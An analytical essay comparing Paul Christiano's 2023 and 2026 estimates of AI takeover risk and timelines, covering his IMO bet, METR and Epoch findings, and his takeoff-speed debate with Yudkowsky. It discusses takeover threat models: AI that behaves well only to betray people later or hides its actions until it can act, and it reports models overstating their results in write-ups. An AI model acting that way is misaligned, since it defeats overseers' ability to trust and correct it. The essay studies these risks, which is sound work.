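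Others were more optimistic than Christiano. He told AI Impacts that many machine learning researchers expected developers to try a lot of things, run into problems and solve most of them. Bove's article quotes two critics of AI warnings in general, though neither was responding to Christiano. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Meta, said it was "utterly impossible" for AI to develop uncontrollable abilities overnight. The computer scientist Perry Metzger thought it would take years or decades before AI could revolt, which would probably give its creators time to steer it.

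LeCun's objection doesn't apply to Christiano, who said on the same podcast that the most likely way for people to die was not an AI that "comes out of the blue". Metzger's is harder to dismiss, because Christiano also expected a period in which people could react. But he said they might use that time to make themselves dependent on AI. He asked Filan to imagine ten bad employees per person, doing nearly all the work, including the work of most militaries. People might not notice anything was wrong. They would be like a rich man who keeps giving instructions to his subordinates and can never find out why nothing happens. By the time they wanted to take the work away from AI, they would have nobody else to give it to, and the AI systems could stop them.

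Christiano did not think argument alone could settle how likely this was. In 2019 he expected the evidence to come from more capable AI systems. If an AI behaved well only so that it could "stab you in the back later", even after developers had made a modest effort to prevent this, he said he would have to accept that such things really happen. In his replies to readers in April 2023, he still listed that kind of deception among the unknowns.

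## Comparing the old and new numbers on the same terms

Christiano's 2023 and 2026 estimates can't be compared directly because they cover different periods and outcomes. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. His September 2026 estimate of 15% covers only the three years to September 2029, so the lower number doesn't show that he has become less worried. He also gave roughly even odds of a ruined future in 2023 and called takeover a coin flip in 2026. This doesn't show that his view is unchanged, because the 2023 odds included wars and dystopias, while the 2026 odds are for takeover alone.

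| Date | Event | Window | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI systems that humans build | No limit | All things considered | 15% |
| April 2023 | Any AI takeover | No limit | All things considered | 22% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by AI systems that humans build | No limit | No effort to avoid it | About 50% |
| Autumn 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | By 2030 | Allows for slowdowns | 15% |
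| Autumn 2023 | Same | By 2040 | Allows for slowdowns | 40% |
| September 2026 | Loss of control | 1 year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Same | 3 years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Apparently all things considered | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | Quickest and easiest way | About 50% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | No slowdown | About 1/3 |

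Christiano has given no new percentage for mass death or for a ruined future in general, so takeover is the only event with estimates from both 2023 and 2026. Only the 2026 takeover estimates are tied to dates. The two rows on Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that capture most of a star's energy, supply the dates missing from the 2023 estimates. Christiano told Patel in autumn 2023 that he had last thought about those two figures six or nine months before, so they come from about the same time as his April post.

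### Splitting the risk into two factors

The risk of a takeover within some period is the product of two probabilities:

chance that powerful enough AI arrives in the period × chance that it takes over in the period, if it arrives

A 10% risk of takeover could come from a 20% chance that AI arrives and a 50% chance of takeover if it does, or from a 50% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of takeover after that. Someone whose estimate doubles may have changed their mind about when AI will arrive, how well people will control it, or both. Christiano's published totals don't show which, so estimating the two factors requires combining statements he made on different occasions. He did not do the calculations below and might reject some of the results.

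"Powerful enough" should mean powerful enough to take over, but Christiano has never said exactly where that threshold lies. His November forecast comes closest to defining it, since Patel introduced the forecast as a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government. The 2023 estimates are messier because the 15% for takeover included any takeover that happened before human cognitive labour was basically obsolete, according to the text reproduced in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*.

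### The risk before 2030

In 2023, Christiano gave a 15% chance that extremely capable AI would arrive by 2030 and a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at some point. Multiplying the two gives about a 2% risk of a takeover by 2030, assuming that AI that arrives early is no more dangerous than AI that arrives late.

Christiano probably thought AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early, as he had told AI Impacts in 2019. If early arrival doubles the danger, the implied risk by 2030 is 4.5%.

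His September 2026 estimate of 15%, for a period ending about four months before 2030, is three to seven times the figure implied by his 2023 views. The multiple falls to about two to five if one starts from his 2023 estimate of 22% for all takeovers. It is unclear which comparison is better, because the extra 7 points were for takeovers by AI that other AI systems build, and in an intelligence explosion AI systems would do most of the building.

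These multiples are probably too low, because the 2023 figure covered nearly seven years, and about half of that time had passed without a takeover by September 2026. Christiano told Patel that his probability was perhaps spread more uniformly over the coming years than Dario Amodei's. If Christiano's probability was spread evenly, his 2023 views would imply only about 1–2.5% remaining risk between September 2026 and 2030. His actual estimate was 15%, roughly six to twelve times as much.

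The yearly figures lead to a similar conclusion. Christiano's 2023 estimates imply a risk of about a third of a percentage point per year, or two-thirds if early AI is twice as dangerous. In September he estimated 4% for the coming year and roughly 6% for each of the two years after that. His September estimate for the coming year was therefore six to twelve times what his 2023 views implied. If his November answer means 10%, that is 15 to 30 times what they implied.

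His total risk, with no deadline, has probably also risen, though by much less. September's 15% already accounts for about two-thirds of the old 22%. The new total would exceed 22% if he thinks a world that reaches September 2029 without a takeover still has more than about an 8% chance of one later (7 points out of the remaining 85). At 6% a year, the cumulative risk would pass 8% in less than a year and a half. His total could still be 22% or less if he expects the danger to drop sharply after 2029, perhaps because people will have solved alignment by then, but nothing in his September statement suggests that he does.

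### The risk once superintelligence exists

The November figures allow an estimate of the second factor, the chance of takeover if powerful enough AI arrives. Suppose AI can't take over within a year unless it is superintelligent. Christiano gave superintelligence about a 1/3 chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. Somebody might slow down, so his overall probability of it arriving must be at most about 1/3. A 10% risk of takeover then requires at least about a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives, compared with 15–22% in 2023.

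Another reason that 30% is a minimum is that it counts only takeovers that happen before the year ends, and a superintelligence that arrives in the tenth month might not take over until the fourteenth. But the minimum would be lower if weaker AI could take over. If 2 of the 10 percentage points came from systems short of superintelligence, the other 8 would imply a minimum of only 24%.

Mowshowitz summarised Christiano's podcast answer as a risk of more than 10% if developers don't slow down significantly, but the wording suggests that Christiano was giving an overall figure. If Mowshowitz is right, the takeover risk and the chance of superintelligence are both conditional on no significant slowdown, so dividing the first by the second still gives at least 30%.

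Christiano's 2023 figure was an average over every date on which AI might arrive, while his 2026 figure is only for arrival within a year. That is one of the worst cases, because it leaves so little time to solve alignment or prepare governments. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't by itself show that he has become more pessimistic about controlling AI.

Suppose that in 2023 Christiano had put the chance of takeover at 30% if AI arrived by 2030 and at about 12% if it arrived later. With a 15% chance of early arrival, the average is (15% × 30%) + (85% × 12%), or about 15%, which is what he published. If he then learned that AI would arrive by 2030, his estimate would double to 30%, even though he had not changed his mind about how dangerous AI is in either case. This example is invented, but it fits his figures and Mowshowitz's view that little in Christiano's picture has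 changed apart from the timing.

The 30% also depends heavily on reading the November answer as a plain 10%. With September's 4%, the same division gives a minimum of 12%, which is below both of the 2023 figures. But he probably thought superintelligence within a year was less likely in September than in November, so the lower result doesn't show that he had become more optimistic. If he put the chance of arrival at one in five, 4% would imply a 20% chance of takeover given arrival. If he put it at one in ten, 4% would imply a 40% chance. He didn't give a chance of arrival in September, so the 4% can support almost any conclusion about the chance of takeover given arrival.

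The three-year estimate also lacks a probability of arrival. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) gives two other people's forecasts that can stand in for it. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Combining Erdil's forecast with Christiano's 15% risk implies a 75% chance of takeover given arrival. A 50% chance of arrival implies 30%. Both results are a little too high because Christiano's three years end about nine months later. The chance of arrival would have to be at least 68% to bring the risk of takeover given arrival down to the 22% of 2023.

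One pair of estimates is better matched. In 2023, Christiano gave a 50% chance of takeover in a world that makes no effort to avoid it, and in Toronto he gave coin-flip odds for a world that builds AI in the quickest and easiest way. Those conditions aren't identical, but both involve very few precautions.

The 50% estimate of takeover risk has to allow for the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive within three years. If the chance of arrival is one in three each year, it adds up to about 70% over three years, and a 50% takeover risk implies a risk of about 71% if superintelligence does arrive. This is higher than his 2023 estimate of 50%, but not by much more than his answers varied from day to day. So his view of what happens when people are careless may hardly have changed.

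### Are the numbers too soft to compare?

Christiano would probably object to some of this arithmetic, since he warned readers in both years not to treat his takeover estimates as precise. He also called his 2023 forecasts for the arrival of AI "pretty made up". When Patel pressed him on those forecasts, he worked out that some of his other guesses implied 60% by 2040 instead of 40%, and said he had no idea which number he would endorse on reflection.

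Multiplying rough estimates produces an even less certain result. If three inputs are each off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of eight. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel, and the result is more typically off by a factor of about three.

Christiano also might not have given the implied 2% himself, even though it follows from his stated views. If someone had asked him in April 2023 for the chance of a takeover by 2030, he might well have said 5% without multiplying anything. People's probabilities for related questions are often inconsistent, particularly when they answer months apart.

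Christiano's numbers are still worth comparing. If they were too imprecise to distinguish 0.3% from 10%, he would have had little reason to publish them, and a thirtyfold difference is hard to explain by imprecision alone.

The forecasts are also harder to compare because they define the AI differently. The April 2023 post was about powerful AI, the forecast that autumn was about AI that could build a Dyson sphere, and the November 2026 forecast was about superintelligence. These sound very different. A Dyson sphere, as Christiano understood it, would supply about a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

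But he thought the three milestones were quite close together. He told Patel that for the world to have a Dyson sphere by 2030, AI would probably need to be doing human jobs within three or four years, which leaves two or three years for everything else. He seemed to think that AI able to do literally all human cognitive labour would come only weeks or months before the Dyson sphere. The superintelligence in his November forecast would have to be at least about that capable, so the 2023 forecast is a better match for it than you would expect from the names.

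AI that makes most human labour obsolete would come before AI that can build a Dyson sphere. If the gap is two years, Christiano's probability for the first by 2030 was the same as his probability for the second by 2032, which is 20% on a straight line between his two forecasts. His other remarks allow a slightly higher figure. He gave even odds that AI would be smart enough after about three or four more years of growth, and even odds that it would then fit into people's jobs without a lot of extra work. Multiplying these gives 25%, before he subtracted anything for delays.

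If the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is 25% instead of 15%, the implied takeover risk by 2030 rises from about 2% to nearly 4%. It reaches 11% if we also use the 22% risk for all takeovers and assume early AI is twice as dangerous. That is still below September's estimate of 15%, but the difference is too small to mean much. The definitions therefore matter a great deal for the comparison up to 2030. They matter less for yearly risks, because moving the milestone only raises the chance of arrival in any one year from about 2% to between 3% and 4%.

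Christiano described day-to-day variation of about a factor of two, so an error of that size is a reasonable test of the differences. The next table gives the ratio of each 2026 figure to its 2023 counterpart, first as calculated and then with every input wrong by a factor of two in the direction that shrinks the difference. A ratio below 1 in the last column means that such errors could explain the apparent increase.

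| What rose | As calculated | With twofold errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of superintelligence in the coming year (November) | 15 times | 4 times |
| Risk of takeover in the coming year (November, read as 10%) | 30 times | 4 times |
| Risk of takeover in the coming year (September) | 12 times | 1.5 times |
| Risk of takeover by about 2030 (September) | 7 times | 0.8 times |
| Chance of takeover given arrival (November) | 1.4 to 2 times | About 0.2 times |

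The first two increases remain even after allowing for some further doubts. The 1/3 chance of superintelligence assumes that nobody slows down, while the 2023 forecast allowed for slowdowns. If the chance of a slowdown cuts the 1/3 in half, the first ratio is still about 2 after all the twofold errors. The second ratio also falls to about 2 if we assume that early AI is twice as dangerous. Under that assumption the September one-year ratio falls below 1, so errors could account for that increase, but only if they were all in the same direction.

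It is therefore safe to say that by November 2026 Christiano thought superintelligence within a year was far more likely than his 2023 forecasts implied. He also thought takeover within a year had become much more likely, if his podcast answer meant something near 10%. His estimate of the risk up to 2030 probably rose too, but that conclusion depends on the errors not all running in the same direction.

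A twofold error in just one of Christiano's estimates could account for the apparent rise in the chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. His percentages are consistent with his having become more pessimistic about controlling AI, less pessimistic, or neither, so his arguments are better evidence of whether and how his view changed.

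## Why he now expects powerful AI sooner

In 2018 Christiano saw a reasonable chance that AI would replace humans in most economically useful work within 20 years. By November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. His older forecasts allowed for an early arrival, but he spread the probability over decades because he knew of no trend that would narrow it down.

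### His forecasts since 2018

| Date | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | AI that replaces humans in most economically useful work | "a reasonable chance" within 20 years |
| February 2022 | Transformative AI | About 25% by 2040 |
| 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| September 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Several months to several years |
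| November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year, if nobody slows down |

The first forecast comes from an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview released in October 2018. Its phrase "a reasonable chance" could mean 15% or 40%, so it is too vague to compare closely with the later forecasts. Christiano added that there was no compelling evidence that AI would arrive so soon.

He was unsure partly because nobody knew how much intelligence science requires. He told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess if it is designed for the game, though chess had once seemed very hard because players feel they are using all their intelligence. Science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he didn't know how much better. He thought it conceivable that an AI only as smart as a crow, but built for science,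 would far outcompete human scientists. If that was right, powerful AI could come much earlier than one would expect from a comparison with the human brain.

He didn't expect it within the next two or three years, though. He said AI safety researchers didn't yet have to gather wherever the most dangerous systems were being built. He hoped they would if the world ever faced a significant prospect of existential risk within two years, which it now does by his 2026 estimates.

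By 2023 Christiano had given numerical estimates, and Patel asked him why his estimate for 2030 was as low as 15%. Christiano placed himself between people who see AI getting smarter very fast and people who think everything takes a long time. He said AI systems were improving so quickly that he found it hard to name anything that would stop them. But he saw little proof, even in principle, that they could do very useful intellectual work, and he thought three or four years wasn't long for them to start doing people's jobs.

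He also had specific doubts. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, and he thought this would teach them less as they got smarter. Long tasks might be a bigger problem. A model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but it may take a month of work before anyone can tell how well an AI employee has done. In the worst case, he said, costs would rise in proportion to the length of the task. Even a model that was smart enough might need a lot of "schlep", such as collecting data for each job and changing how people work.

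Even so, he sympathised more with people who couldn't see how powerful AI could take more than three years to arrive than with people who were sure it would take more than eight.

Patel asked what would move Christiano's estimate for 2040 to 20% or 60%. Christiano said every new generation of models would shift his guess a little, and a trend in the economic value of AI's work might shift it more. Once AI systems were doing some jobs, forecasters could extrapolate from those jobs to others, instead of from impressions of a chatbot to all research. Unfortunately, he said, by the time such trends were clear, people would probably be a year or two from "the end of days".

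This helps explain how his forecast could move so far in three years. Someone who expects no useful warning until late has to spread the probability across many possible dates at first, then shift a lot of it at once when the warning comes. So the jump in 2026 doesn't by itself show that his 2023 forecast was unreasonable.

Some of his doubts had also weakened by 2026. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and tracks the length at which AI succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put this length at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. That is still far short of a month's work, but such rapid growth would be surprising if long tasks were as expensive to train for as Christiano had feared.

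### The Olympiad bet

Christiano lost his best-known bet about AI progress. He and Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 about how AI improves, and they wanted a prediction they disagreed on that could be tested within a few years. They chose AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students get nine hours over two days to solve six very hard problems.

Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a February 2022 LessWrong post called *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They staked their credit as forecasters on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could reach a gold-medal score under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance at no more than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at no less than 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at less than 4%.

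In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, but took up to three days on a problem. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold that year, within the time limits. Both models solved five problems and failed the sixth. Christiano had lost on the medal, but not on the hardest problem, which he had given AI a 4% chance of solving.

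Yudkowsky's win was modest, because he also thought a gold medal was unlikely. He had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so an observer who had trusted the two equally should have moved to two-to-one in Yudkowsky's favour. Without a gold medal, the observer's trust in Christiano should have risen only from 50% to about 52%, since Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

In the 2022 post, Christiano said that losing the bet would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He also thought it would be some evidence against the gradual takeoff he expected, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and less on steady growth in scale.

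By the time he lost the bet, he had already moved to 40% for other reasons, but he could still make another update of the same size. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, and doubling them again gives about 57%. Losing the bet might therefore explain a median before 2040, but not a one-in-three chance within a year, which took much more evidence.

He had said in advance that a silver or bronze medal wouldn't surprise him, so his error seems mostly to have been underestimating how soon AI systems would go from silver to gold.

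### Mathematics in autumn 2026

About fourteen months after the Olympiad result, AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars, though formal validation could take several years. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. OpenAI published one of the October results, a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus.

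Hardly anyone had forecast this. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at top conferences were surveyed about when AI would solve a problem of this kind, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and had been more optimistic than most, gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had thought that AI might do well on hard problems with known answers but still struggle to come up with new ideas. Former Google head Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

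Christiano cited the mathematical results in November and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. The results matter for AI research because the usual reason for thinking it was safe from automation was that it needs new ideas, which had just stopped being a barrier in mathematics. And if AI could go in little more than a year from matching talented teenagers at mathematics to solving problems that had defeated professionals for decades, a model that is mediocre at AI research today might not stay mediocre for long.

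But mathematics is probably easier to automate than AI research. An AI can try a thousand proofs, and a computer can check each one with little computing power. Testing a new training method usually means training a model with it, which takes time and expensive chips, and a method that works on a small model may still fail on a large one.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested something close to Christiano's question in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). In October it reported on whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human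 method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

A single task can't settle whether AI research is next. Someone who tested AI on one famous open problem in mathematics in 2025 would also have seen it fail. Still, the test is a reason not to treat the mathematical results as proof that it is.

### METR's report on Anthropic

Christiano's other evidence was about AI research itself. On November 5, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had access to the company's internal data. Progress across the industry had sped up in 2024, so the earlier period was already fast.

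METR's estimate is rough. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration was due to AI. The rest would come from ordinary causes such as more staff or more computing power. Outsiders can't easily check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up.

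If a milestone was four years away at the old pace, it is about three years away at 1.3 times that pace, two years away at twice the pace, and about sixteen months away at three times. The middle estimate alone only halves the remaining time, so it couldn't have turned a forecast of 2040 into one of 2027. To forecast 2027, someone would already have to believe that powerful AI was fairly close, or expect the pace to keep rising.

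The 80% matters because of the second possibility. If AI is the reason Anthropic's pace doubled, better models may raise it again without anyone deciding to do so, whereas a company that doubled its pace by hiring twice as many people would have to keep hiring to go faster.

Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. They calculated that AI alone was now speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which was five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%. Counting 80% of a doubling gives the same figure, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. With the same share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 1.2 to 2.4.

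They then asked when AI would become a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They tried several methods:

- A straight line through AI's recent gains in research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, reaches this point in the second half of 2027.
- Extrapolating Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research work AI does gives late 2027.
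- Extrapolating people's reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, although people may exaggerate.
- The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. It gives a later date if it also has to match a slower pace in May 2026.

Most of these methods rely on recent data about a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the results are too early. The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They also couldn't confidently explain why their earlier model had failed, which makes the corrected one harder to trust.

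### The evidence for longer timelines

A month before METR's report, Google DeepMind looked at its own progress and found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the company attributed its latest model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

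Both findings could be right. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or the two companies may measure progress differently. But if AI can write most of a leading company's code without making its models improve any faster, the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how close an intelligence explosion is. Google DeepMind's position later became less clear. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains.

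Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued most directly against Christiano's forecast. He told Patel that he and Christiano mainly disagreed about whether better AI could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data. He thought the evidence was too weak to give that possibility much credence, and estimated a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion over the next three years. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

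Erdil still expected AI to advance, and predicted that systems in 2027 would be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, agreed that the difference between 20% and more than 50% was not huge, and that either figure warranted serious planning.

Many people who use AI at work are more sceptical than Erdil. The first objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026) came from a reader who uses AI all day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel had himself argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. The reader's experience is decent evidence about the products on sale, but Christiano worries mostly about systems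 that companies use internally to do research.

Revenue is a more awkward subject for Christiano, because in 2023 he had named economic value as a trend that might help him judge how close powerful AI was. His November interview with Patel included a segment on why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Revenue itself was high in 2026. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic were together already earning at a rate of $100 billion a year in July, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. But slowing growth would be surprising if AI were about to take over most jobs. It is easier to reconcile with AI speeding up AI research first and the rest of the economy later.

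### Did he change his mind too late?

Mowshowitz thought forecasts were moving in the right direction after METR's report, but that many people "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". AI companies had been describing their internal progress for some time, and he asked what people had expected METR to find when it looked inside Anthropic. He also worried that some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation instead of one possibility.

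Mowshowitz aimed this at forecasters in general, and it applies to Christiano only in part. Christiano's September forecast already allowed for the full automation of AI research within months, so he didn't need METR's report to take the possibility seriously. But if his estimate of one-year takeover risk did rise between September and November, and METR's report was one of the reasons, Mowshowitz could fairly ask why the report surprised him.

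There is better evidence that he was slow to update in 2023. He told Patel that his 40% estimate for 2040 probably dated from before ChatGPT's release, or before he had seen GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He was apparently still quoting a forecast he hadn't revised after some of the most important evidence in years.

The direction of Christiano's changes is also weak evidence that he was underreacting. He moved towards earlier dates from 2022 to 2023, from 2023 to September 2026, and probably again by November. Forecasters who have taken full account of the evidence shouldn't be able to guess which way they will move next. The evidence is only weak because three moves in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

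Mowshowitz quotes Christiano as saying in the November interview that he was "generally very happy" with many of his past AI predictions. Mowshowitz thought that even the people who had expected fast progress had underestimated its speed.

Nearly everyone else had also underestimated how fast AI would progress. When Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggested that whatever they promised in six months would usually arrive in six to 18 months.

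Todd's mistakes show how this happened. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how such scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores very low may be only a few steps from doing well.

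Anyone who had predicted very fast progress regardless of the evidence would have scored well over those 18 months, so those scores don't show that it is always right to expect AI sooner. Even *AI 2027*, one of the most accurate forecasts Todd looked at, was early, as events moved at 70–90% of its pace.

By late November, people who had followed the same evidence still disagreed a good deal:

| Forecaster | What arrives | Forecast |
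|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028, without a substantial slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1/3 by November 2027, if nobody slows down |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
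| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years |

Christiano's estimate is just below the low end of Lifland and colleagues' range, for a similar kind of AI and a window about six weeks shorter. He isn't an outlier in this group, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them changed their forecasts within weeks of each other after reading the same report, and some also persuaded one another. Häggström, who was shortening his timelines that month, cited Christiano's interview as a further reason.

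The debate had also shifted towards earlier dates. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation made him the sceptic in November 2026, but in 2023 Christiano's own median for AI that could build a Dyson sphere was later than 2040.

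## How his view of takeoff speed compares with his 2018 argument

Christiano's timelines have clearly shortened, but it is harder to judge whether he has also changed his mind about takeoff speed. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* is the best-known defence of a slow takeoff. In September 2026 he wrote that AI might become superintelligent within about six months of taking over AI research.

### The 2018 test

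In the essay, Christiano defines a slow takeoff by world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth. Christiano warned that a slow takeoff would last only a few years and that people "could easily drop the ball". One early reader told him that "slow" was a misleading name.

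The test is about what the world looks like just before AI becomes overwhelming. Christiano expected "merely very powerful" AI to come first and raise growth to perhaps 50% a year, probably years before anyone built something much stronger. By then, strange things would already be happening and people would probably be alarmed. He thought supporters of a fast takeoff were picturing a world much like 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

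Christiano never ruled out a fast takeoff. In later discussions he gave it about a 30% chance, and gave 10–20% to the more extreme version that Yudkowsky expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* said he had inherited the "gradualist torch" from the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008. It added that he was a gradualist only in relative terms, since he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

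Christiano had meant the threshold to be more abrupt than anything in history. A reader then pointed to a dataset in which economic growth had sped up that sharply twice, around the time of the agricultural revolution, though over far longer periods. Christiano was sceptical of the data but conceded he had been wrong. He suggested that a fast takeoff would resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

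### His case against a sudden jump

Christiano argued that because developers try to make AI as useful as they can, someone should build a system that transforms the world fairly quickly before anyone builds a slightly better one that transforms it overnight. If it is worth spending some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth spending half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one and collect enormous profits in the meantime.

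One objection to Christiano's argument for gradual takeoff comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours, but only humans build nuclear power stations, so a fairly small change seems to have produced an enormous jump in ability. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for technological ability, and that a process can steadily improve the trait it selects for while other traits change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

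He gave a similar answer to people who thought AI lacked one crucial ingredient, such as a general ability to learn. He argued that technologies rarely depend so heavily on a single insight, and that AI had not done so up to then. He also argued that if general learning ability was extremely valuable, developers would use even a slow and expensive version of it, so it would appear early, while it was still weak.

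His most important reply was that AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre version would already speed up research somewhat, so the feedback would build gradually. He applied the same reasoning to the moment when the last human leaves the process. By then humans would be adding only a little, so removing them would not suddenly speed up progress.

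### The 2021 exchange and the 2022 post

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in an online chat, and Christiano then joined to argue with him. Yudkowsky accepted that mediocre self-improvement might come first, but thought it might come only a month or an hour before great self-improvement. He compared AI to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons but grows without limit at 1.001, even though the two reactors are almost identical.

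He also argued that small improvements in ability can cause large changes in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well until it can hide everything, at which point it can act. Its ability to conceal things might have risen only slightly in between.

Yudkowsky expected no economic boom before an AI killed everyone, with world output growing at around 5% a year until then. He said regulation limits how fast much of the economy can move, so designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is of little use if approval takes years. He also doubted that the decisive system would come from the most crowded and best-funded part of the field, since the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic bomb had not come from such areas.

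Christiano answered that big jumps mostly happen where people haven't spent much money. He thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was such a case, because a large company had entered a field that individual programmers used to lead. He thought AI systems capable of ending the world would come from an industry that had invested trillions of dollars, where it would be much harder to pull far ahead.

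When Yudkowsky pressed him for something concrete, Christiano gave as a milestone AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. He said it might then take another six months to double the pace again, "and then 3 months, and then...". If the intervals kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into the year after the first one. This can't literally happen, but the leading defender of slow takeoff was already describing an intelligence explosion in 2021. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether the world would see it building up.

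Christiano was more explicit in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), where he wrote that most intellectuals wildly overestimated how long AI would take to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. He thought this would more likely take years than decades, with "a real chance that it's months". He also thought AI might go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing a large majority of it within a few years, and he saw no strong barrier that would hold it near human level.

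He also agreed that there might be no clear warning, and that people might not reach a consensus about the danger until AI already posed a serious existential risk every year. This is more pessimistic than *Takeoff Speeds*, in which he thought nearly everyone would probably be alarmed in advance.

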